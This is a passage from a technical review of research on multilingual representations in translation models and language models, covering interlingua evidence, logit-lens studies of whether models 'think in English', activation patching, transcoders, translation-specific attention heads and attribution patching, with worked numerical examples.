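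Kudugunta and colleagues found that languages clustered by family and by branches within families. Serbian and Croatian were each other's nearest neighbours even though their training text used different alphabets and shared no word pieces. The alphabet had some influence on the word vectors but less towards the top of the encoder. The team warned that the influence of family is hard to separate from others, such as politics, which affects what people write on the web.

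Two of the results bear on whether the network learned an interlingua. When it translated into English, its representations of the source languages became more similar from layer to layer, but even at the top of the encoder they were far from perfectly aligned. When it translated from English, the hidden states for the same English sentences grew apart from layer to layer depending on the target language, so they weren't an interlingua. The encoder can vary them this way because its input includes a marker for the target language.

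Later studies still disagreed. Those that used t-SNE tended to find sentences aligned by meaning, while those that used SVCCA tended to find an influence of the target language. Qu, Ding and Watanabe (2024), in *Languages Transferred Within the Encoder*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They had their networks translate sentences into the language they were already in, a task absent from training, and used the resulting hidden states as a reference for each language. The encoder states for German→English became steadily more similar to those for English→English with each layer. Qu and colleagues conclude that the encoder moves a sentence's representation towards the target language, where sentences with the same meaning line up. In zero-shot translation this often fails, and the hidden states stay mixed with those for translation into English. This would explain the separate region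 in Google's Portuguese–Spanish picture. It also means that clusters of sentences with the same meaning need not be evidence of a language-neutral space.

### An interlingua layer by design

*A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation* (Lu, Keung and colleagues, 2018) describes a network built at Amazon whose encoders couldn't see the target language, so their states couldn't depend on it. Each language had its own encoder and decoder, with one shared layer in between. This layer turned a sentence of any length into 50 vectors. The decoders received no other information about the source, and the network used no language markers.

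This design alone didn't produce a common representation. After training only on translation to and from English, the network scored below 1 BLEU on zero-shot translation between French and Russian. Lu and colleagues worked out why. The English decoder read only sentences from the other languages, and the other decoders read only English. No decoder ever read both English and German, so nothing pushed an English sentence and its German translation towards the same vectors. Zero-shot translation began to work when they added the task of reproducing a sentence in its own language:

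| System (BLEU) | French→Russian | Spanish→Chinese | Spanish→French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single shared network, zero-shot | 8.8 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Interlingua layer, zero-shot | 18.2 | 17.7 | 30.1 |
| Translation through English | 20.9 | 26.0 | 31.8 |
| Direct training on the pair | 28.3 | 32.4 | 41.4 |

Lu and colleagues took all the results in the table except their own from another team's paper, so the systems may differ in other ways. But decoders could use the layer's output with languages they had never been paired with, which is better evidence of a shared code than a cluster in a plot.

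Their other test is weaker than it looks. They trained a classifier on the layer's output for English restaurant and business reviews, and it then sorted French reviews into positive and negative with 91.1 per cent accuracy and German ones with 89.2 per cent. But 88.5 per cent of the French reviews and 86.7 per cent of the German ones were positive, so labelling every review positive would have been nearly as accurate.

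### Splitting a vector into concept and language

Mathewson's *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* (2026) is the most detailed recent study. It examines a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for 200 languages, with twelve encoder layers and 1,024 numbers in each hidden state. The encoder receives a marker for the source language, but only the decoder receives the marker for the target language, so the encoder can't show the dependence on the target language that Kudugunta and colleagues found.

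Mathewson took 101 concepts from the Swadesh list, a linguist's collection of basic words such as "water", "night" and "dog", in 135 languages. The encoder processed each word in two ways: on its own, and inside the English carrier sentence "I saw a … near the river." In both cases Mathewson averaged the hidden states of the word's own tokens, which gave one vector for each of the 13,635 combinations of concept and language. He then split every vector into four parts:

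e(c, ℓ) = ē + μ_c + s_ℓ + ε(c, ℓ)

Here ē is the grand mean, the average of all the vectors. The concept part μ_c is the average vector for concept c across all languages, minus the grand mean. The language shift s_ℓ is the average vector for language ℓ across all concepts, minus the grand mean. The residual ε is what remains.

An invented example with two concepts, two languages and two numbers per vector shows the arithmetic:

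| | French | Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| Water | (9, 9) | (7, 1) |
| Fire | (1, 9) | (3, 1) |

The grand mean is (5, 5). The average for water is (8, 5), so its concept part is (3, 0), and fire's is (−3, 0). The average for French is (5, 9), so its shift is (0, 4), and Finnish's is (0, −4). For French "water", the grand mean, concept part and shift add up to (5, 5) + (3, 0) + (0, 4) = (8, 9), which leaves a residual of (1, 0).

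In the original vectors, French "water" is slightly closer to French "fire" (8 units) than to Finnish "water" (8.2 units). Subtracting each language's shift changes the French vectors to (9, 5) and (1, 5) and the Finnish ones to (7, 5) and (3, 5). Now the two words for water are 2 units apart, and so are the two words for fire, while the averages for water and fire are still 6 units apart.

The squared lengths of the parts, summed over all four vectors, are 36 for concept, 64 for language and 4 for the residual. These add up to the total variation of 104, so concept accounts for 34.6 per cent of the variation, language for 61.5 per cent and the residual for 3.8 per cent.

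Mathewson calculated the same shares for NLLB-200, and also a separation ratio, the average distance between different concepts divided by the average distance between translations of the same concept. Each distance depends on the angle between two vectors. A ratio near 1 means that the vectors don't group by concept.

| | Bare words | In the carrier sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Concept share (%) | 44.7 | 64.4 |
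| Language share (%) | 25.7 | 3.8 |
| Residual share (%) | 29.6 | 31.8 |
| Separation ratio, original vectors | 1.15 | 2.25 |
| Separation ratio, language shift subtracted | 2.46 | 2.69 |

Any table of vectors can be split this way, so the evidence comes from the sizes of the parts, not from the equation itself. When Mathewson shuffled the concept labels within each language, the ratio was 1.01, so the separation depends on concepts having similar vectors across languages.

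The rise from 1.15 to 2.46 somewhat overstates the role of language. Subtracting only the grand mean, which is the same for every language, raised the ratio for bare words to 1.76. The language shifts account for the remaining factor of 1.4.

For pairs of languages with different scripts, the ratio for bare words still reached 2.60 after the subtraction, so similar spelling doesn't explain the result. The distances between concepts also look sensible. The model's vectors for two concepts, such as "man" and "person", tend to be more similar when at least three language families use a single word for both, even in languages that have a separate word for each.

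Languages still differ in ways that one shift can't remove. These remaining differences account for about 30 per cent of the variation and aren't just noise, because related words such as "man" and "woman" tend to deviate in the same direction within a language. Languages with little training data lie further from the shared centre. Some concepts align much better than others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement between languages, "night" scores 0.91 and "louse" 0.12.

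### How far the evidence reaches

The carrier sentence makes languages look more alike than they do when words are presented alone. Each foreign word sits among the same English words, and attention mixes information from those words into its hidden states. This shared context largely explains the drop in the language share from 25.7 to 3.8 per cent, so the figures for bare words better reflect how the encoder handles another language. Those figures still show substantial overlap, but they don't suggest that language hardly matters.

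The layer-by-layer results come only from the carrier sentence and 39 of the languages. The average similarity between translations of a concept rises from 0.35 in the first layer to a peak of 0.86 in layer 10 (the eleventh of twelve, since Mathewson counts from 0), then falls to 0.80 in the last layer. The separation ratio, however, is highest in the last layer, at 4.01, because different concepts move apart even faster than translations do.

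Mathewson suggests that the last layer adds grammatical detail for the decoder, since the fall is mostly in pronouns and verbs. The carrier sentence may also explain part of the fall, because its gap only fits nouns, and a sentence like "I saw a we near the river" would be rare in the training data.

Single words are also a narrow test of meaning. "Bark" on its own could mean the covering of a tree or the sound a dog makes, and Mathewson found poor alignment for several such ambiguous words. More importantly, testing single words can't show whether the encoder represents who bit whom in the same way across languages, and translation depends on that as much as on the word for "dog". Johnson and Kudugunta and their colleagues used whole sentences, but they measured only overall similarity, which may depend mostly on the individual words.

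The largest gap is that Mathewson's study can't show whether the decoder relies on the concept part, because the language shifts were subtracted from saved vectors, outside the running model. Stap (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, came closer by comparing the context vectors that the decoder receives when it translates the same sentence from different languages into English. French and Portuguese had a similarity of 0.86. But across languages, similarity had a correlation of only 0.28 with how much a language gained from training alongside the others. Differences in quality between separately trained systems had a correlation of 0.56 with that gain, which rose to 0.77 when they were combined with similarity. Stap also trained a system with an added penalty that pushed the context vectors of different source languages together, and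 translation from languages with little data improved. A more shared representation therefore seems to help, although a system trained to have one may work differently from NLLB-200.

A direct test would change the hidden states while NLLB-200 translates. If the decoder relies on the concept part, replacing the part for water with the part for fire should make it write the word for fire in any target language. Replacing the French shift with the Finnish one should not change the translation. Researchers have patched concepts across languages in a similar way in general language models. The idea of an interlingua has also been influential in work on those models.

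## Whether language models think in English

Translation systems such as NLLB-200 learn from translated text. A general language model learns to translate as a by-product of predicting ordinary text, most of which is usually English. English made up 89.7 per cent of the training text of Llama 2, a family of Meta models from 2023, and Chinese only 0.13 per cent. Llama 2 can still translate French into Chinese, and many people assumed that it converts the French into English first. In this research, "thinking in English" usually means only that a middle layer seems to favour English words when read with a tool such as the logit lens. Much of the dispute is about how much this result depends on the tool.

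### English words between French and Chinese

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, gave Llama 2 four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word without one. The prompts ended like this ("中文" means "Chinese"):

```
Français: "montagne" - 中文: "山"
Français: "fleur" - 中文: "
```

The prompt contains no English, and the correct continuation is 花 ("flower"). Wendler and colleagues used only Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary and have a single-token English translation, so they could use the logit lens to compare the probabilities of 花 and "flower" at every layer.

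In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the lens spread probability almost evenly over the 32,000 tokens up to layer 40. It favoured the English word from layer 41 to layer 70, and the Chinese word only in the last ten layers. The order was the same in the smaller Llama 2 models and in Mistral-7B, a model from another company. It was also the same for translation into German, French, Russian and even Estonian. The one clear exception was a task in which the model only had to repeat a Chinese word, where the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English word.

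This could mean that Llama 2 translates "fleur" into "flower" and then "flower" into 花. Or its middle layers may hold a concept that belongs to no language but lies nearer to the English word's vector than to the Chinese one. An invented example with two numbers per vector shows how the second explanation could work. The first number represents the concept of a flower, and the second represents language, with English negative and Chinese positive. Suppose the unembedding matrix contains (2, −1) for "flower" and (1, 1) for 花. A middle-layer state of (3, 0) is neutral between the languages, but its logits are 6 for "flower" and 3 for 花, so the English word is about 20 times as probable. If later layers add (0, 3), the logits become 3 and 6, and 花 is about 20 times as probable as "flower". The lens would show English in the middle layers, even though the state moved directly from neutral to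 Chinese.

Wendler and colleagues prefer this second reading, and describe the model's internal language as "concepts that are biased toward English". They suggest that English words lie closer because the model saw so much English in training. Their main evidence is a measure they call token energy:

E(h)² = mean of cos²(h, u_t) over all tokens t / mean of cos²(u_s, u_t) over all pairs of tokens s and t

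Here u_t is the row of the unembedding matrix for token t, and the cosine measures how closely two vectors align. At an energy of 100 per cent, a hidden state would be as close to the vocabulary as a typical token is. The energy stayed at around 20 per cent while English was dominant and rose to about 30 per cent when Chinese became dominant. Most of a middle-layer state therefore has little to do with the next word, and the logit lens can't detect that part.

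This doesn't refute the first reading. A model that had already selected "flower" would still have to represent the instruction to answer in Chinese, and that information could account for the low energy.

### The language in the middle follows the training text

If the English words came from something general about language models, they should also appear in models with less English in their training text. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, applied the logit lens to three models of the same size as they produced Japanese:

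| Model | Training text | Language in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
| Swallow | Llama 2 with further training, 90% Japanese and 10% English | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | Half English, half Japanese | Mostly Japanese |

LLM-jp's middle layers favoured Japanese over English when the model produced Chinese, and English over Japanese when it produced French. Because Japanese and Chinese share many characters, Zhong and colleagues used only words that the two languages write differently.

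Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) make the strongest case for English in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* They had four models write whole sentences and checked whether each word's English equivalent appeared in the logit lens. The results for Mandarin are the easiest to interpret, because no Mandarin word is spelled like an English one. The English equivalent appeared for 71 per cent of Mandarin words in Gemma-2-27B, which Google trained mainly on English, 69 per cent in Mixtral-8x22B, 55 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B and 41 per cent in Aya-23-35B, which covers 23 languages. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but words such as "the" and "of" rarely did in Llama and Aya.

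Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards topics such as animals, using vectors computed from sentences in different languages. Vectors from English sentences worked best, even better than those from the language the model was writing in. They conclude that the models choose content words in a space centred on English.

The steering result is more informative than the lens results because steering changes what the model writes, but the result has another possible explanation. A model trained mostly on English probably represents English sentences more accurately, so averaging over them may give a cleaner estimate of a concept that all the languages share. Schut and colleagues did find that the vectors for a concept were fairly similar across languages, though not identical. Under either explanation, English has an advantage, but the model doesn't have to form English words before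 producing Dutch ones.

### Moving a concept from one translation to another

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching to test whether a model can use a concept separately from its language. Their first experiment, on the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, went as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt that asks for the German word for "book" in Italian, and save the hidden state of the prompt's last token at one layer.
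2. Run it on a second prompt, which asks for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. At the same layer, replace the last token's hidden state with the saved one.
3. Let the model finish, and see whether it favours "book" or "lemon", and in which language.

| Layer patched | Favoured answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

The middle row shows that the output language reaches the last token at an earlier layer than the concept does. By layer 12, the saved state carries the instruction to answer in Italian but not yet the concept of a book, so the later layers still take the concept of a lemon from the second prompt.

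This leaves open how the model represents the concept. It might use one representation of a book for all languages and convert it into the output language. Or it might have separate representations for German, Dutch and so on, with a separate conversion for every pair of languages.

In the next experiment, Dumas and colleagues patched the word to be translated instead of the end of the prompt. They replaced the hidden states at the French word for "lemon", from some starting layer upwards, with those at the German word for "book". When they started at any layer up to 15, the model answered with the Chinese word for "book". Both hypotheses predict this, because the model might have switched to its German-to-Chinese conversion.

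Averaging separates the two. Dumas and colleagues ran prompts with the words for "book" in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, averaged the five sets of hidden states, and patched in the result. Suppose the hidden state for the word in language i is a shared concept c plus a language part s_i. Then the average is

(1/5) Σ (c + s_i) = c + (1/5) Σ s_i

Averaging the representations of "book" across languages raised the probability of the Chinese word for "book". Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages gave no such gain, so the benefit came from combining languages. The average keeps the concept in full, while the language parts blur together. If each language had its own representation of a book, translation should have got worse, because the model would have learned only to convert between pairs of languages and not to handle a mixture.

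One of the five words was Chinese, which may have made a Chinese answer easier. Dumas and colleagues avoided this problem in a further experiment by patching averaged concepts into prompts that asked for a dictionary definition. For English definitions, none of the source words was English. The model's definitions were about as good as, or better than, those it produced when the prompt contained the word itself. The translation result also held for several other models, including Llama 2 70B, Mistral 7B and the smaller version of Aya 23.

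These experiments are good evidence against a separate set of concepts for each language, but weaker evidence against thinking in English. If Llama 2 converted all five words into an English "book", the five states would still have much in common, and averaging them would still work.

### Models that never saw English

One way to separate shared concepts from English ones is to train a model without any English. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2026), Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained a twelve-layer GPT-2-style model on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese. They compared it with models whose training text also included English, in shares from 20 to 90 per cent.

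A transcoder is a substitute for a model's feed-forward blocks. The numbers inside a real block are hard to interpret, because each one takes part in many different computations. A transcoder receives the same input as the block, but has to reproduce the block's output from a small number of active features. (The sparse autoencoders described earlier rewrite a hidden state; a transcoder imitates a computation.) In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute directly to the outputs of later blocks:

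f_ℓ = ReLU(E_ℓ h_ℓ + a_ℓ)

output of block m ≈ Σ D_(ℓ→m) f_ℓ + b_m, summed over layers ℓ up to m

E and D are matrices learned in training, a and b are offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This substitute leaves the attention heads unchanged and lets researchers trace which features led to a prediction.

Harrasse and colleagues scored each feature by how evenly it was active across languages. A feature that responds only to Arabic scores 0, and one equally active in every language scores 1. In the twelve-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, high in the middle and lower again at the end. The model trained without English followed the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6, so features common to several languages don't require English.

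The last layers contain a few features that are active on at least half of all tokens in one language. On some prompts, Harrasse and colleagues set the original language's features to zero and added the new language's features, using their values from a translation of the prompt. The right word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, but to make it the top choice they usually had to alter more features or try different strengths. These late features therefore influence the output language but don't fully control it.

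These models are tiny, though the rise and fall also appeared in Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. Anthropic reports something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used the same core features for smallness and oppositeness, then converted the result into the language of the question. Larger models shared more of these features between languages.

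### Three readings of the same hidden states

Most claims about whether language models think in English rest on the logit lens. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) tested how much the choice of tool matters by reading the same hidden states in three ways, in up to twelve models and 27 languages.

They first used the logit lens. It has trouble with changes of format between layers, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* showed that it also favours some tokens regardless of the text. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average predictions differed from the model's final ones by four to five bits in most layers. For comparison, the final predictions of a small model and one about 75 times its size differed by 0.0068 bits. Such a general bias could inflate the share of English, but it couldn't pick out "flower" from the whole English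 vocabulary.

The second reader, the tuned lens, makes its correction for each layer with a learned matrix A_ℓ and offset b_ℓ, and reads

logits_ℓ = W_U (A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

leaving out a normalisation step. Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ until the reading matches the model's own final prediction as closely as possible. This makes the tuned lens better at forecasting the output, but a poor tool for finding a detour. If a middle layer holds "flower" and the model ends with 花, training rewards the lens for turning the one into the other. Wendler and colleagues rejected it for this reason.

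The third reader ignores the vocabulary. It is a Gaussian mixture model, which describes each language as a cluster of hidden states with its own centre and spread. Bayazit and colleagues fitted one cluster per language at every layer, using up to 100 prompts in each language. For a new hidden state, the probability of language i is

q(i) = N_i(h) / Σ_k N_k(h)

where N_i(h) is the density of cluster i at the point h, and the sum covers all the candidate languages.

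To compare the lenses with the clusters on ordinary text, Bayazit and colleagues decoded a few words from each layer with a lens and had a language classifier label them. Each method, whether lens or clusters, then gave a probability for each language. Dominance is the highest of these probabilities. The pivot rate is the share of prompts for which the most probable language isn't the relevant one, such as the language of the prompt. If a method gives Turkish 0.5, English 0.3 and French 0.2 for a Turkish prompt, its dominance is 0.5 and the prompt doesn't count as a pivot. Another method that gives English 0.6 and Turkish 0.4 for the same prompt has a dominance of 0.6, and this counts as a pivot to English.

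The three methods differed systematically. The logit lens gave English the most probability, especially for models that were only moderately good at other languages, such as Llama-3.1-8B. The tuned lens moved probability towards the languages of the task, as expected from its training. The clusters also favoured those languages, and showed much less English than the logit lens did between the middle of the network and three-quarters of the way through.

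The results also varied with how multilingual the model was, which Bayazit and colleagues measured mainly by accuracy on INCLUDE, a set of exam-style questions in 44 languages:

| Model | INCLUDE accuracy (%) | Logit lens on translation prompts | Pivots according to the clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 27.7 | English often stays probable | To English and other languages |
| Aya-23-8B | 40.1 | Less English | A temporary rise in pivots to English |
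| Apertus-8B | 53.1 | Still less English, and the target language rises earlier | Almost all to languages other than English |

Multilingual ability didn't fully explain the differences between models. OLMo-2-7B, at 33.8 per cent, fell between Llama 2 and Aya. Dominance dropped sharply early in those two models, but OLMo-2-7B's clusters stayed clearly separated through nearly the whole network. Further training to follow instructions made little difference in any model, even though such training often relies heavily on English. In versions of OLMo-2 and Apertus saved at different stages of training, the lens and the clusters seldom gave the same top language.

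Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the readers capture different aspects of how a model handles languages, and that none of them directly reveals a single internal language. They can't tell which reader is best because there is no independent record of a model's "real" internal language. The readers disagree partly because they measure different things. A lens estimates which word a hidden state would produce if the network stopped there. The clusters estimate which language's text usually gives rise to such a state, so by design they tend to recognise the language of the prompt.

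### Which claims survive

An earlier version of the clustering method made languages appear mixed by discarding the information that distinguishes them. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) examined this version in 21 models. Before fitting the clusters, it keeps only the directions along which hidden states vary most, enough to cover 98 per cent of the variation. In every model where it reported heavy mixing of languages, it kept only two directions at the layer with the most mixing, whether the hidden states had 1,024 numbers or 5,120. A probe restricted to the retained directions identified the language no better than chance, while a probe on the discarded ones identified it with 96 to 99 per cent accuracy.

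Bayazit and colleagues used the same 98 per cent cut-off on other models. Their finding that languages mix early in the network may therefore be partly an artefact of the cut-off, and it needs checking with the discarded directions included.

Even so, languages mix in several of these models. Holmström and colleagues also used a measure that keeps all the directions and counts how often a token's five nearest neighbours include tokens from other languages. Across the 21 models, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.90 with performance in other languages after training on English tasks. In models such as Qwen3-8B, hidden states from different languages lie close together, but a probe can still tell which language each came from. A hidden state can contain both a shared concept and a language, so it may be a mistake to ask which one language the model is thinking in.

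The claim that middle layers hold concepts usable across languages has the best support, because Dumas and colleagues changed the model's answers by moving those concepts around. The steering experiments show that English has an advantage in models trained mostly on English, but not that such models translate everything into English and back. LLM-jp and the model without English show that language models in general don't need to do this. It is less clear whether Llama 2 needs to, because none of these experiments removed the English word from its middle layers to see whether the Chinese answer got worse. Figures such as Schut and colleagues' 71 per cent hold only for the logit lens, and another method of reading the layers could give a very different number for the same model.

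The evidence for shared concepts comes largely from simple words like "book" and "lemon". Dumas and colleagues point out that they didn't test concepts tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods and close to nature. A model might represent such a concept quite differently, since most languages have no single word for it.

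## Which parts of a language model carry out translation

The patching experiments with "book" and "lemon" replaced whole hidden states while the model translated single words, so they don't show which components carry out translation or whether the model handles full sentences the same way. Two studies address these questions by intervening on attention heads. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, looked for the heads that make a model translate and those that determine the output language. Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, looked for heads that pass on the content of the source sentence, and asked whether the model also uses them for tasks in a single language.

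### Spoiling a prompt in two ways

Lasnier and colleagues divide translation into two subtasks, writing in the right language and keeping the meaning. They gave models a prompt with five example translations and a new sentence, but no instruction, so the model had to infer the task from the examples. Then they spoiled the examples in one of two ways. An invented case for English to French shows the difference:

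| Source | Clean example | Right meaning, wrong language | Right language, unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The train is late. | Le train est en retard. | El tren llega tarde. | Il pleut depuis hier. |
| She bought a lamp. | Elle a acheté une lampe. | Ela comprou um candeeiro. | Le musée ferme à midi. |

Every version ends with the same new sentence. Examples in the wrong languages still show that the task is translation, but not that the answer should be in French. When the French sentences are unrelated to the English ones, the examples show only that the answer should be in French.

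With single words, a researcher can simply measure the effect on the next token, which is most or all of the answer. A sentence has many tokens, and spoiled examples affect some of them far more than others. Suppose the new sentence is "The cat is asleep" and the reference translation is "Le chat dort". Many French sentences start with "Le", so this word is fairly likely even after unrelated examples, but "chat" is likely only if the model is translating. To find such positions automatically, Lasnier and colleagues gave the model the reference translation up to each token in turn. They compared its predictions for that token after the clean examples (P) and after the spoiled ones (Q):

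D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ_t P(t) log(P(t) / Q(t))

The sum runs over the vocabulary. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two predictions agree and large when tokens that are likely after the clean prompt are unlikely after the spoiled one. The researchers patched at the position where the divergence was largest, although in Gemma-3-4B, patching at the first token or a random one gave much the same top heads.

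Each head's patching score is

Δ = log p(y | spoiled prompt, head patched) − log p(y | spoiled prompt)

where y is the correct token at that position. The patch replaces the head's output with its average over many clean prompts. If this raises the probability of "chat" from 0.1 to 0.3, the score is log 3, or about 1.1.

Lasnier and colleagues tested 20 translation directions, from English into ten languages and back, in models of the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Only five to ten attention heads, under 1 per cent of the total, had clearly high scores, and they were largely the same in every direction. They call the heads that restored the language "language heads" and those that restored the match in meaning "translation heads".

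The two groups of heads were mostly separate. For the top 5 per cent of each kind, the Jaccard index (the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one) was 0.13, so about 23 per cent of each list was also on the other. This is more overlap than chance would produce, since two random lists would share only about 5 per cent, for an index of 0.03.

### Steering and removing the heads

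To test whether these heads are enough to produce translation, Lasnier and colleagues turned the heads' average outputs into steering vectors. They gave Google's Gemma-3-12B a sentence with no examples or instruction, and added the vectors as it wrote. With 1 per cent of the heads of each kind, the translations were about as good as those the model produced when told to translate. Translations from English averaged 34.9 BLEU. Lasnier and colleagues compare this with 37.5 for a prompt with five examples, but in their table 37.5 is the average over all directions, including those into English, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

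Steering only one kind of head gave much lower scores. For five English sentences that were to be translated into French, vectors from the translation heads alone produced sensible translations, but two were in Chinese and one in Spanish. Vectors from the language heads alone always produced French, but only three of the five answers were good translations, and the other two were just "Vrai" ("True"). The subtasks are therefore less separable than one would expect from the labels. Perhaps a model that has just read an English sentence and is pushed towards French will often translate without further prompting.

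The researchers also set the heads' outputs to zero while the model followed an explicit instruction to translate. Removing 1 per cent of either kind did much more damage than removing random heads, but the damage depended on the direction:

| Heads removed | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Language heads | Quality collapses as the model mixes languages | Quality declines gradually |
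| Translation heads | Quality declines gradually, with omissions and repeated source text | Quality drops sharply |

Without its language heads, the model began one sentence in French, switched to Spanish for "dióxido de carbono" and finished in English. Translations into English stayed in English whichever heads were missing, probably because English is the model's default. Given a passage about how the scientific method guides research, the model without its translation heads wrote only one French sentence, which said that science aims to understand the world around us.

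The translation heads' vectors from one translation direction also worked about as well in another, as long as the language vectors matched the desired output language. The main exception was Wolof, which the model writes poorly. When Lasnier and colleagues converted the vectors into vocabulary tokens, the language vector for French gave "French", "Québec" and "France", while the vector for equivalence gave a jumble of fragments in many scripts. The jumble is weak evidence of a language-neutral meaning, since a vector unrelated to any particular word could also produce one.

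### What an averaged vector can carry

A steering vector averaged over many sentences is the same whether the model is translating a weather report or a recipe, so it can carry the task, something like "write an equivalent of this in another language", but not the content of one sentence. That content has to reach the translation through other parts of the network. The patching experiment has the same limit. The new sentence was identical in the clean and spoiled prompts, so a head couldn't score highly by carrying its meaning. The experiments separate the instruction to preserve meaning from the instruction to use a certain language, which differs from disentangling "meaning from language", as the paper's subtitle describes it.

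Every direction also had English on one side, so the results can't show whether a model uses the same heads to translate from Hindi to Arabic, or whether it relies on English in some way. Non-English pairs may well be different. In *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) tested 15 models on 22 language pairs and found consistently lower translation quality for pairs without English, although they used different texts for the two groups.

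### The interlingua hypothesis

Brinton and colleagues started from the content. Their interlingua hypothesis holds that a language model translates by reading the source sentence into a space of features tied to no particular language or task, then writing the target sentence from those features. The model would already need this space to read and continue ordinary text, so it wouldn't need separate machinery for each pair of languages. Earlier work had looked for an interlingua mainly in systems built for translation. Brinton and colleagues make three predictions about general language models:

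- Translation quality should depend on the model's competence in each of the two languages, with nothing specific to the pair.
- Some components should matter both for translation and for tasks in one language.
- Training on ordinary text in a weak language should improve translation almost as much as training on translated sentences.

For the first prediction, they measured BLEU scores between 18 languages in two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B. They then fitted a linear formula,

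BLEU = β_S l_S + β_T l_T + β_0

where l_S and l_T are the model's competence in the source and target languages. The bilinear version adds the term β_ST (l_S · l_T). R² is the share of the variation in BLEU that a formula accounts for:

| Measure of competence | Llama, linear | Llama, bilinear | Aya, linear | Aya, bilinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how well the model predicts text) | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
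| Accuracy at telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences | 0.294 | 0.294 | 0.235 | 0.236 |
| Margin of preference for the grammatical sentence | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.233 | 0.234 |
| Global MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 0.739 | 0.741 | 0.510 | 0.510 |

The product term adds almost nothing and wasn't statistically significant for any measure. Brinton and colleagues conclude that translation quality depends on the two languages separately.

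The choice of measure matters much more than the extra term. Perplexity, the most direct measure of how well a model handles ordinary text, explains almost none of the variation, but it is hard to compare across languages because they split into tokens differently. The best predictor is the score on a test of knowledge. A model may answer the test's questions in Greek partly with what it learned from English text, so the score may already reflect how well the model connects languages.

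### What a product can and can't detect

The bilinear formula can only test whether skill in the source language counts for more when skill in the target language is high. A pair-specific effect could take other forms. Suppose that translation between Spanish and Portuguese gets five extra points because the languages are so similar. Another pair with the same two competences would have the same product, so the formula couldn't add the bonus for one pair without adding it for the other.

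A significant product term would also fit the interlingua hypothesis quite well, so its absence is weak evidence for the hypothesis. If reading a sentence preserves 80 per cent of its meaning and writing preserves 50 per cent of what remains, the translation keeps 40 per cent, the product of the two.

Brinton and colleagues report a better test. They gave each of 24 languages one number as a source and another as a target, both estimated from the BLEU scores, and predicted each pair's score by adding the source language's number to the target's. This accounted for 93.2 per cent of the variation in Llama's scores and 87.9 per cent in Aya's. Any effects specific to pairs must fall mostly within the remaining 7 to 12 per cent, which also includes noise. The language numbers could absorb some of these effects, since a language far from most of the others would look like a bad target. The result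 is good evidence that pair effects are modest, but it doesn't show that monolingual competence is the cause, because the language numbers were estimated from translation scores.

Other studies suggest that the remainder isn't all noise. Qian and Scherrer found lower quality for Chinese to French than for French to Italian, even though the models' vocabularies cover all three languages well. In Llama-3.2-3B, quality correlated at −0.57 with a general measure of the distance between two languages. But they didn't control for each language's own difficulty, and a language such as Tamil is both far from English and has little training text. *Information Loss in LLMs' Multilingual Translation* (2025) included both factors in one regression and found a significant interaction between them, although with over 120,000 data points even a tiny interaction can be statistically significant.

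### Estimating the effect of every head at once

For the second prediction, Brinton and colleagues needed to know how much each head contributes to getting a source sentence's content into the translation. They took a correct translation r and measured how much more probable it was after its own source sentence than after a different one:

M = log p(r | matching source) − log p(r | other source)

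Then they estimated how M would change if they replaced a head's output at the end of the prompt with its output from the run with the other source. They did this for 100 examples in each of the 56 translation directions among eight languages. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so patching them one at a time would have taken more than five million runs.

Attribution patching replaces those runs with an estimate from calculus. A backward pass, the same calculation that networks use in training, gives the gradient of M with respect to every head's output at once. The estimated effect of a head is

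gradient of M × (z_orig − z_cf)

where z_orig is the head's output for the matching source and z_cf its output for the other one. Each example needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass, however many heads there are.

The estimate assumes that M changes in a straight line between the two outputs. Suppose a head's output is a single number z, and M = 4z − z². If z is 2 for the matching source and 0 for the other, M falls from 4 to 0, so the true effect is 4. But the gradient is 4 − 2z, which is zero at z = 2, so attribution patching would estimate the head's effect as zero. *AtP* (2024) describes saturated attention as a common cause of this error in real models. When attention is saturated, small changes have almost no effect, but a large one would.

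Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to the patch. If δ is the change in the head's output and H the matrix of second derivatives of M, the leading error is

½ δᵀHδ

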